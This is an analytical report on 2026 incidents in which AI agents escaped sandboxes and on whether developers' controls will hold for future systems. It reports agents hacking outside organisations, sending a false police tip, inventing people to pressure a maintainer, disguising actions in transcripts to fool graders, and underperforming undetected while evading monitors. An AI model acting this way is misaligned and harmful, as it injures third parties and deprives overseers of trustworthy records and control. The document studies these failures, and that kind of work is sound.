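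Oversight depends on such monitoring and on accurate records of what a system did. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had disguised one recorded action as another, though only on a small scale. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. Their stated aim was always to fool the grader, not people, but incident investigators rely on the same transcripts.

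Most agents also went along with the attack although they recognised that it was out of bounds. Of the 533 agents on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined. A few refused, and some of them openly objected to the attack.

OpenAI attributes part of the failure to safeguards it had but was not using. Neither the protections around its public products nor the monitors that read a model's chain of thought covered these evaluations, although the monitors already covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding work. In later tests, the standard ChatGPT setup reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is somewhat less convincing because the company had by then used what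 it learned from its investigation to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

Training, which is meant to shape behaviour, had probably reinforced the habits that the sandbox later failed to contain. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents tried to probe the surrounding infrastructure more and more often, and some of these attempts earned rewards. One agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received a high score.

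### Anthropic's cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

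In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems, and the model then entered a security company's infrastructure.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The misconfiguration was a failure of input control, but the models' conduct was mixed. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be attacking real systems, then convinced itself that it wasn't. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic notes that this is consistent with newer models behaving better, though three uncontrolled cases can't establish it.

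Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth break-in, from January, that the first search missed and the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is the best available evidence that serious cases at Anthropic are rare, but it depends on the internet access leaving visible traces and on a Claude model judging other Claude models correctly.

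Less serious cases were more varied. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude running commands on an outside server, submitting real forms, accessing restricted data and evading limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects minimal. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which the police system marked as spam, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In another case, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee while a company researcher was using it for ordinary work, so better test environments would not have prevented every incident.

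Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems in tests before release. An AI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June, but the Australian government did not receive a report of it until 10 September. By contrast, METR (2026) said at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

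The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had a failure in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which was common practice when measuring the most a model can do. AISI catalogued 19 actions against real people or organisations that the task did not authorise, spread across 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

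The rate in these tests, 10 of 122 runs or about 8%, is not a good estimate of the rate in ordinary sessions. The public can't get these models in the configurations that AISI tested. The task was also unusually hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led agents to conclude that it had no legitimate solution. The runs were not independent either, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

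The rate also varied widely between models. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 combined. Anthropic's first search found a much lower rate, six runs out of 141,006, or about 0.004%, even though it covered only runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. But in those six runs Claude broke into a real organisation's systems, whereas AISI counted unauthorised actions of any kind against real people or organisations. Both rates depend on how each organisation set up its tests and what it counted.

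The result still matters for premise 1. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed those instructions. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and AISI says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### How long it took to notice

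| Case | Stage | Boundary crossed | Who noticed first | Detection and disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January | Hacking evaluation | An outside party's systems | Anthropic, in August | About 7 months; public on 9 September | Searched 481 million transcripts |
| Anthropic, from April | Hacking evaluation | Systems of three organisations | Anthropic, on 24 July | About 3 months for the earliest; public on 30 July | Stopped all hacking evaluations |
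| OpenAI, from 12 May | Training | Isolation from other agents and the internet | An OpenAI team, in late May | About 2 weeks; public in August | Repaired the shared service in July, then resumed |
| OpenAI, 9 to 19 July | Hacking evaluation | Hugging Face, two other outside services and OpenAI's own infrastructure | Hugging Face | Hugging Face went public on 16 July; OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so on 21 July | Quarantined the main model's weights and delayed training |
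| Anthropic, 18 July | Internal test on live websites | A police department's tip form | Anthropic, on 28 September | 72 days; public in October | Cut live internet access from all internal evaluations |
| AISI, 25 to 28 July | Government capability test | Real people and an open-source project | AISI's security team, on 28 July | Up to 3 days; public on 4 August | Ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
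| OpenAI, 20 September | Training | Limited internet access | OpenAI | Same day; public by 25 September | Paused most work on its strongest models for 11 days |

The recent cases seem to have come to light faster, partly because the table leaves out any failures from September that are not yet public. The police tip, sent in mid-July, stayed hidden for ten weeks, and the Philadelphia police called the delay unacceptable.

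AISI ended the runs within an hour of the alert, but the alert came up to three days after the behaviour began. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

Developers can't rely on outsiders to notice intrusions by their models. Hugging Face detected its intruder and reported the breach to law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed anything.

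Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the organisations whose controls failed. The main exception is the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, which concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier failures in training or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say they disclosed any redactions that were important to their conclusions.

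Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. Arrangements like this have started to improve. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic said it had given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, along with the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

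### The pauses

Both companies interrupted work because of these failures, and OpenAI did so twice. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

The second pause began on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across boundaries that should have separated them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found.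 It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

This campaign took place after the repairs of July and August. OpenAI had strengthened its security and restarted its largest run, but within a month it had another escape and a new list of weaknesses. Its procedures had still improved, in that this time it stopped work on the day of the escape. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

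Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it began checking its records. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it explained at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By October, the training pause had ended and the company had extended its ban on live internet access to every internal evaluation.

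### Failure, or learning from failure?

One can read this record as refuting premise 1. During training and testing, a developer controls the machines, the network and the model, and has no customers to satisfy. If developers can't contain a system under those conditions, their practice doesn't seem to be evidence that they will contain a far more capable one.

Anyone who takes this view has to explain why so many of the controls were missing rather than defeated. Anthropic's machines were online by mistake, AISI had opened the connection on purpose, and OpenAI's monitors were not running. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. These facts count in favour of the safeguards, but they support premise 1 less because it is about what developers actually do, and a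 developer that leaves a good monitor switched off has not controlled its pipeline.

The record can also be read as showing that small failures came first, people found them and practice changed, much as Drexler predicted. The changes are considerable. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken, which addresses one of the main causes of the July attack. AISI now requires a specific justification before it gives agents internet access. OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to look for similar cases of its own.

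The order of events does not fit this account well. Developers learned very little from the really small failures. Anthropic's January break-in was the kind of early warning that Drexler had in mind, but nobody noticed it for seven months. At OpenAI, a team saw the agents' behaviour in May, and an alert followed in June and an outage in July, but the evaluations continued. Practice changed only after the agents had broken into another company. Learning from small failures requires somebody to notice them, recognise what they mean and have the authority to stop the work. Anthropic did not notice its failure in January, and OpenAI did not recognise what its failures meant in early July.

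Before July, premise 1 was mostly true only in a formal sense. Developers' pipelines had controls, but these did not reliably cover the most capable models at the stages when those models had the fewest restrictions. After July, developers are better described as learning. A forecaster can reasonably count the new monitoring and stopping rules as evidence about future practice, but they had been in place for only a few months by the end of 2026, and the September escape happened after the first round had been introduced.

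The record also leaves out any incidents that nobody detected. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and the public knows the details of only a handful of cases. The same report says that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from its monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the patches.

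Most of the cases that came to light were easy to notice. The agents in July sent tens of thousands of messages and crashed a service. A system that did less, or that hid its actions from people as some of these agents tried to hide theirs from a grader, would be harder to find. One of the July investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If later systems are better at hiding their actions, people will find and learn from fewer of their small failures, and a year with few known failures would be poor evidence that the controls had improved.

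## Is the path to general AI known?

The repairs that developers made in 2026 fit the systems they had then. They are evidence about advanced systems only if developers will build those systems in much the same way, as premise 2 claims. The usual objection is that nobody knows how to build general AI, but people mean three different things by this, and only one of them contradicts the premise.

Some people mean that today's systems lack a component. A common candidate is continual learning, the ability to learn during use and retain what was learned. A language model stores its lasting knowledge in its weights, which normally stay fixed after training. Anything it learns during use has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. If developers added continual learning to a large language model, the result would be a recognisable successor to today's models,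 and premise 2 would still hold.

Others mean that the paradigm (the family of methods that share a basic way of producing capability) is wrong. On this view, nothing developers add to language models will turn them into general AI, so premise 2 is false.

The remaining claim is that no forecaster can tell in advance which method will succeed. Someone can believe this and still think language models are the most likely to succeed. The claim limits how confident anyone should be in premise 2, but gives no reason to think the premise is false.

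### How finely should we describe today's methods?

How continuous AI methods look depends on how much detail the description includes. In 2020 the leading language model, GPT-3, was essentially a very large text predictor. By 2022 developers were training such models on human feedback and had found that the models did better when they wrote out intermediate steps. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 added large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, and developers have since trained models to work as agents with tools. Methods have changed several times in six years. But throughout that period a few well-funded firms have kept training large neural networks with growing amounts of data and computing power.

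Someone who predicted in 2020 that the leading AI system of 2026 would be a huge neural network from a rich company would have been right about Astra, but wrong if they had also expected it to answer at once, without writing out its reasoning. That mistake matters for oversight because OpenAI's monitors, one of the main controls of 2026, depend heavily on reading this reasoning, which was hardly part of how AI systems were developed in 2020.

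A forecaster can make premise 2 nearly certain by describing present methods vaguely enough, but a description that vague won't reveal much about control. The details worth tracking are the ones that controls depend on: whether training still costs so much that only a few firms can do it, whether most learning still happens before release, and whether people can still read some of the system's reasoning.

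### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. It begins with five assumptions about how AGI will arrive. The closest to premise 2 is "current paradigm continuation", the assumption that the present way of building frontier AI will remain the dominant way of making it more capable for the foreseeable future.

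Shah and colleagues define the paradigm very broadly as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capability, and finding algorithms that do so more efficiently. They also include tools and the software that turns a model into an agent. Their examples of what falls outside the paradigm are emulations of uploaded human minds and systems that make minimal use of learning. OpenAI calls its reasoning models a new paradigm, while Shah and colleagues treat o1 as part of the current one, but both are describing the same change at different levels of detail.

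The assumption could fail if progress slowed to a crawl before AI became dangerous, or if a new paradigm displaced the current one. Against a slowdown, Shah and colleagues point to the growth of the inputs. The computation behind the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, faster than mobile phones spread in the 1980s. Better algorithms also halved the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the two gains multiply, effective computation grows each year by a factor of

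$$4 \times 2^{12/8} \approx 11,$$

or roughly 185,000 over five years.

Shah and colleagues rely on a 2024 analysis by Jaime Sevilla and others to judge whether training runs can keep growing. Sevilla and his 
co-authors examined electrical power, chips, data and the minimum time a network needs for each training step, and concluded that a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be technically feasible by 2030. Developers would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, which Shah and colleagues think plausible because wages make up more than half of the world economy.

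The weaker step is from more computation to more capability. Researchers have found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as computation $C$ increases, roughly as $C^{-\alpha}$ for some small positive $\alpha$, across six orders of magnitude. A developer can use this law to predict how well a larger model will predict text. But nobody knows what level of error, if any, corresponds to being able to run a laboratory. Shah and colleagues seem aware of this, since they call the evidence about past progress strong but claim only "reasonable support" for expecting further scaling to bring meaningful gains.

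They argue against displacement on the grounds that the current paradigm has most of the money and trained people, and that companies have little reason to fund a risky alternative while the existing approach is still profitable. They also know of no rival, mature or new, that comes close. The one opposing consideration they mention, that rising costs make a cheaper paradigm more attractive, deserves more weight. A lead in money and data centres mainly protects language models against rivals that need the same resources.

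The evidence also extends only to 2030. Shah and colleagues chose that horizon because they could not make informed estimates of the main inputs beyond it, though they expect the paradigm to last longer. Premise 2, however, concerns advanced systems whenever they arrive. If general AI arrives by 2030, these arguments make it likely that it will come from today's methods. If it takes much longer, premise 2 could be false even if DeepMind is right about the next few years.

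### Smooth progress and its exceptions

DeepMind assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't make large jumps relative to the inputs of computation, data and research effort. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if those inputs grow very fast. The company relies on this assumption to test its safety methods on each generation of systems before the next one arrives. Its approach can tolerate sudden improvements as long as they are fairly small, infrequent and confined to narrow skills.

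Part of the evidence comes from other technologies. When many people work on improving something, they usually divide the work into many smaller problems. A breakthrough on one of them leaves the others as bottlenecks, so the technology as a whole rarely improves suddenly. Katja Grace and colleagues searched for historical exceptions and found several advances worth more than a century of earlier progress on some measure, but Grace concluded that the base rate of such jumps was low.

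AI models' average scores on broad sets of tasks are fairly predictable from the computation used to train them. One study predicted average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation of the model it was predicting. Scores on individual tasks are less regular, though Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step, such as GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems. The two cases they describe both involved a roughly tenfold increase in training computation.

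They also acknowledge that a new way of prompting or organising a model could make it more capable after it has been safety-tested and released. They add that a sufficiently large paradigm shift could create new problems and change the rate of progress, so the historical base rate might no longer apply. Approximate continuity therefore does not independently support premise 2, because its best evidence assumes that the paradigm stays the same.

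The other three assumptions are about how far and how fast AI will go. DeepMind assumes that AI will not stop at human level, since systems already surpass people at chess and at predicting protein structures, and it knows of no principled reason for a ceiling. It treats the date of arrival as highly uncertain because existing forecasts disagree widely. It also considers it plausible that AI research carried out by AI will accelerate. To explain how, Shah and colleagues use a simple economic model in which software efficiency $A$ grows as

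$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

Here $c$ is a fixed stock of computing power, $\theta$ is a constant, $\lambda$ measures how much additional research effort helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth keeps accelerating if $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. The best data come from computer chess, where the estimated ratio is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. In the other fields studied, the median estimates are above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The model leaves out the experiments that real AI research requires, so it probably overstates the acceleration.

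Rapid acceleration would weaken the continuation assumption. If automated researchers did several decades of work in a year or two, they would also have time to look for a better paradigm. Language models might then be used to build a general AI that was not itself a language model. Recognisable developers would still have started the process, but a forecaster who expected the final system to resemble Astra would be wrong.

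### What ARC-AGI-3 adds

Benchmark results from 2026 make an early stall look less likely. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March. In September, less than six months later, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

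The result is relevant to DeepMind's 2025 plan, in which Shah and colleagues postponed work on some risks partly because models were poor at learning new things on the spot. They cited an earlier ARC test as a measure of that weakness and suggested that sufficiently powerful reasoning during use might require "significant architectural innovation". Astra learned much better on the spot than its predecessors, but outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from changes to its architecture.

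Such a steep rise need not contradict approximate continuity. Suppose a game requires 50 correct decisions in a row. A player that gets each decision right 90% of the time finishes about 0.5% of games, since $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. At 99% per decision, it finishes about 60%. ARC Prize scores the games differently, but the example shows how a moderate gain in an underlying skill can turn near-total failure into frequent success. This is only partly reassuring. Shah and colleagues point out that people often care about the measure that jumps, because it reflects whether a system can do the whole task.

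None of this shows that the same line of development leads to general AI. Chess programs kept improving long after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the best are now far stronger than any human, yet they never became general reasoners. Language models have improved across a much wider range of tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that we can't infer a method's limits from steady progress. The ARC games are also small environments with quick feedback, so a player can learn one without building up knowledge over months, which a scientist or company founder has to do.

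Astra's other score, 99.9% on the same day, is harder to interpret. Astra achieved it with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The result could mean that better software around a language model can make up for its limited memory, or that the games require so little memory that a workaround is enough. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

### Byrnes's brain-like paradigm

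Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects general AI to come from a different paradigm, which he calls brain-like AGI. His main argument, from 2025, starts with the human cortex, which he describes as a roughly uniform learning algorithm that begins in a random state and is repeated across some 100 million similar units. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit in the human genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used this one design to invent farming, science and computers, without training data from a more advanced species.

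Nobody knows how the cortex does this. There are dozens of conflicting theories, and the simulations based on them are still toy models. Byrnes infers that at least one powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered. He thinks language models get most of their power from imitating human text, while brains get theirs from reinforcement learning and from planning with a model of the world.

Byrnes illustrates the difference by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new human data. He doubts that they would build up a civilisation's worth of new ideas, the way people did. They might have a new idea, but they would have to keep it in the context window, which he thinks cannot hold centuries of concepts that build on one another.

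The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on its own work. In the simplest version, the model generates text $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and the developer then trains it to predict that text. Training lowers

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x),$$

where $q$ is the model's new distribution. The minimum is at $q = p$, so the model learns nothing. If it samples cautiously and favours likely words, repeated rounds only make it more certain of what it already believed. A better version would let the model think for a long time and train it only on its conclusions. Byrnes expects this to help a little at first. After that, he thinks, the model would absorb its own mistakes and use them as the basis for more.

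This argument works against a model that has only its own output to learn from. An agent that runs experiments, checks proofs by computer or consults people gets outside information, and its developer can train it on results that passed a check. Byrnes points out that mathematicians created their field without proof-checking software. That shows a better learner is possible, but a worse one with more feedback might still succeed.

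Byrnes makes a more radical claim about computing power. He guesses that a brain-like system could reach human level with about a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022, on something like one gaming graphics card. He is right that existing scaling laws don't settle this, since different learning algorithms follow different curves. But his figure rests on his own account of what the brain computes, which many people reject. A brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses. If each needed one byte, the total would be about 100 terabytes, thousands of times more than a gaming card can hold. For his guess to be right, most of that detail would have to be unnecessary for intelligence.

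A weaker version of the claim would still matter. One rough estimate puts the computation a brain performs in a lifetime at $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which cost around $200,000 in 2025. The 2030 training run that Sevilla and colleagues thought feasible would use more than 600,000 times as much. If general AI needed only about as much computation as the brain, many universities and small companies could attempt it, and premise 2 would fail even in its loosest form. DeepMind's plan has a related weakness. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on dangerous capabilities appearing first in frontier models controlled by a few central developers.

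### Wouldn't someone have found it already?

Byrnes thinks an algorithm worth trillions of dollars could have stayed undiscovered until now, though he admits that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with large profits at stake. His examples of ideas that could have come much earlier include wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He adds that no one has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize, and that a hard discovery can still look simple afterwards. In his view, statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a clear framework.

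The suitcases and the bat don't help Byrnes much, because nobody was spending billions to find them. The chain reaction is a better example. Shah and colleagues recount that Ernest Rutherford dismissed useful nuclear power as "moonshine" days before Leo Szilard thought of the mechanism. Byrnes considers the cortex his strongest reply, and it answers the objection as stated. Evolution produced a learning algorithm that researchers haven't found, so their failure shows that the problem is hard but not that it is unsolvable.

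But a stronger objection is that someone should have a partial version of the new algorithm before anyone has a complete one, and the partial version should be useful enough to attract money and attention. Language models developed this way, through years of visible, imperfect systems. Drexler similarly expects small surprises to precede large ones. To predict a sudden arrival, Byrnes has to believe that an incomplete version would be of little use. Today's unimpressive cortical simulations are consistent with that, but they are equally consistent with neuroscience being far from an answer.

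Critics also note that several alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind most language models, match it without clearly surpassing it. They infer that scale matters more than design. A defender of Byrnes can reply that all these designs may share a flaw because people train them in the same way. The evidence fits both explanations, since nobody has tried the algorithm in dispute.

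Byrnes has partly changed his position as language models have improved. In a February 2026 interview, he said he used to predict that they would plateau, but that "plateau" was never the right word, since chess engines haven't plateaued at chess either. He also conceded that, if forced to guess, he would probably have underestimated what language models could do by the time of the interview. He now predicts that they will never match a human brain on some abilities. This claim is more plausible than the old one, but harder to refute, because he could say that any new success involves an ability he never meant.

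### LeCun's narrower disagreement

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who led AI research at Meta for years, also rejects language models as the route to general AI. In September 2026 he called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He set out his alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and announced in late 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would pursue it.

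LeCun proposes systems that learn a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change and how an action will affect it. Unlike a language model, this network would predict an abstract summary of what comes next and ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf in a video. The system would plan by searching for actions whose predicted results come closest to its goals.

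If LeCun is right, general AI will not grow out of text prediction. But his systems would still be neural networks that learn from large amounts of data and search for good actions, so they would fit easily within DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm. A well-funded company could train one in a data centre, test it and offer it as a hosted service. His disagreement with the language-model developers is therefore a much smaller threat to premise 2 than Byrnes's, although both men say that language models won't lead to general AI.

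### What the AAAI survey measured

Many researchers share some of these doubts. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field, along with a survey of its community. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

News reports changed the question. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, made it about language models, and TechSpot made it about adding computing power and data to current models. The original question covers more than language models, but it is about scaling up, whereas DeepMind's definition of the paradigm also includes new algorithms. Someone who expects general AI to come from a much larger language model with one good new idea for memory could answer "unlikely" and still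 accept premise 2. The answers therefore don't show whether most of the 76% think that something is missing or that the paradigm is wrong.

The sample has limits too. AAAI (2025) reports 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. University researchers see less of what the leading companies are building, though they also have a smaller financial stake in it. About a fifth of respondents were students, and 53% were in North America. Respondents could choose which themes to answer. Slightly more than 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI, which studies agents that act in the physical world. So the 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people, those interested enough in AGI to choose the topic.

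Answers on other themes suggest that many respondents wanted to combine methods. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic (based on explicit rules and logic). A language model that calls a theorem prover already combines neural and symbolic techniques, but few people would call it half symbolic. The panel's chapter on embodied AI similarly suggests that researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks for a capable agent, and it identifies no intrinsic obstacle so far.

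Stuart Russell, who served on the panel, was blunter, calling the vast investments in scaling misplaced, according to TechSpot. The survey is also old for this field. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) dates the panel's work to between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before the systems that made such large gains on ARC-AGI-3. Those gains might have changed some answers, but respondents whose doubts were about long projects or work in the physical world would have had little reason to change theirs.

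### Observations that would separate the positions

Another year of rising benchmark scores would do little to settle the dispute, because all sides now expect it. Developers could learn more from tasks on which the sides predict different results.

| Observation | Position it would favour | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A language-model agent builds a large business, or a new field of research, without human direction | Continuation of the current paradigm | People may help in ways that nobody reports |
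| A deployed language model updates its weights for months and keeps improving on unfamiliar work | A component was missing, and developers have added it | The work may resemble its original training data |
| Much larger training runs bring little gain on broad sets of tasks | The current paradigm is stalling | The tests may have become too easy to show further gains |
| World models trained mainly on video beat language-model agents at planning in unfamiliar physical settings | LeCun's alternative | Developers may soon combine the two |
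| A small system with no human text in its training learns many unrelated skills using far less computation | Byrnes's alternative | It may work only in simple environments |

Two of Byrnes's claims could serve as tests. He says that current AI cannot plan, found and grow a company to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human intervention, and he expects that language models never will. He also guesses that if he spent a year inventing an unusual programming language and published none of it, he would use it better than an AI coding agent could. The second test is cheaper, and it is more informative because a company's success also depends on luck, law and customers. An experimenter could give the agent the language's complete manual and months of practice, then check whether it kept building on what it had learned.

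The view that no one can tell which method will succeed should be judged by whether researchers can predict which change will remove a particular weakness. If they repeatedly make such changes and get the results they predicted, the path is becoming better known. It isn't if important advances keep surprising the people who make them, even if every advance so far has come from large neural networks.

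Some of this evidence may arrive too late to be useful. Developers would probably notice missing components and stalled training runs over months or years, as they compared one generation of systems with the next. Byrnes expects the new paradigm to appear suddenly and with little warning, perhaps from a small group that few people are watching. A few more years without a sign of it would therefore lower the probability of his scenario only slightly. They would be stronger evidence against a version in which partial successes come first, since those should be visible in published research well before anyone builds a complete system.

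## Would today's controls work on more capable or differently built systems?

Whoever is right about methods, advanced systems will differ from Astra at least in being more capable. Premise 3a is that today's controls will still work on them. Each control relies on some property of current systems and weakens without it. Tests before release depend on a model behaving in use roughly as it did in testing. Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on the model doing its hard thinking in readable text, and human approval depends on the reviewer being able to follow the work. These properties are mostly by-products of the technology, not choices developers made for the sake of control, and later systems may lack them.

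### Tests that a model recognises

Deployment frameworks depend on tests. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 people, that tests of a system's values can give very different results depending on simple choices in experimental design. This problem arises even when the model does not detect that it is being tested, and a more capable model may detect it.

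Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being under test significantly more often than earlier models. Testers can count such remarks, but Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it, according to Anthropic's system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Thezvi agrees with Anthropic that this had not yet distorted the results much, but he predicts that later models will recognise tests more reliably and remark on it less, partly because it will be too obvious to need comment. If he is right, a fall in the number of such remarks could mean that models have become better at recognising tests.

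Whether a model recognises a test matters only if it then behaves differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those. Testers will see misbehaviour in about 0.1% of cases. They could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but if the model doesn't say when it does, they have to guess. More realistic tests would help only up to a point, because testers can't use a real power station to find out whether a model would attack one.

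Capability tests face a related problem, because a threshold can trigger a safeguard only if the model shows what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model managed to underperform on tests without being detected. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can hide its capabilities, not that it is inclined to. For forecasts about much stronger systems, the ability is still the main worry, because developers would have to rely on those systems not being inclined to use it.

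Developers also increasingly use models to build the tests. The forum post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* points out that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to help debug its own evaluations. The post treats this as a structural problem and does not accuse the model of misconduct.

If tests can't settle how a model will behave, developers have to trust its training more. But OpenAI's chief scientist writes in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how trained behaviour carries over to new situations. One common method rewards a model for following written principles while it works towards a goal. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but broke other boundaries. Another method draws on examples of good conduct in the pre-training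 data. With this method, Pachocki worries that further training on very hard tasks can teach a model to bend its good-sounding thoughts to fit the goal.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Monitoring a model's chain of thought may reveal bad intentions because much of the model's ability comes from reasoning in text. If training rewards only the result, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in that text. Pachocki says OpenAI concealed the raw reasoning of o1-preview, its first product to reason this way, mainly to avoid pressure to make that reasoning look acceptable. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that he and other OpenAI researchers had already called such monitoring valuable but "fragile" in a 2025 paper.

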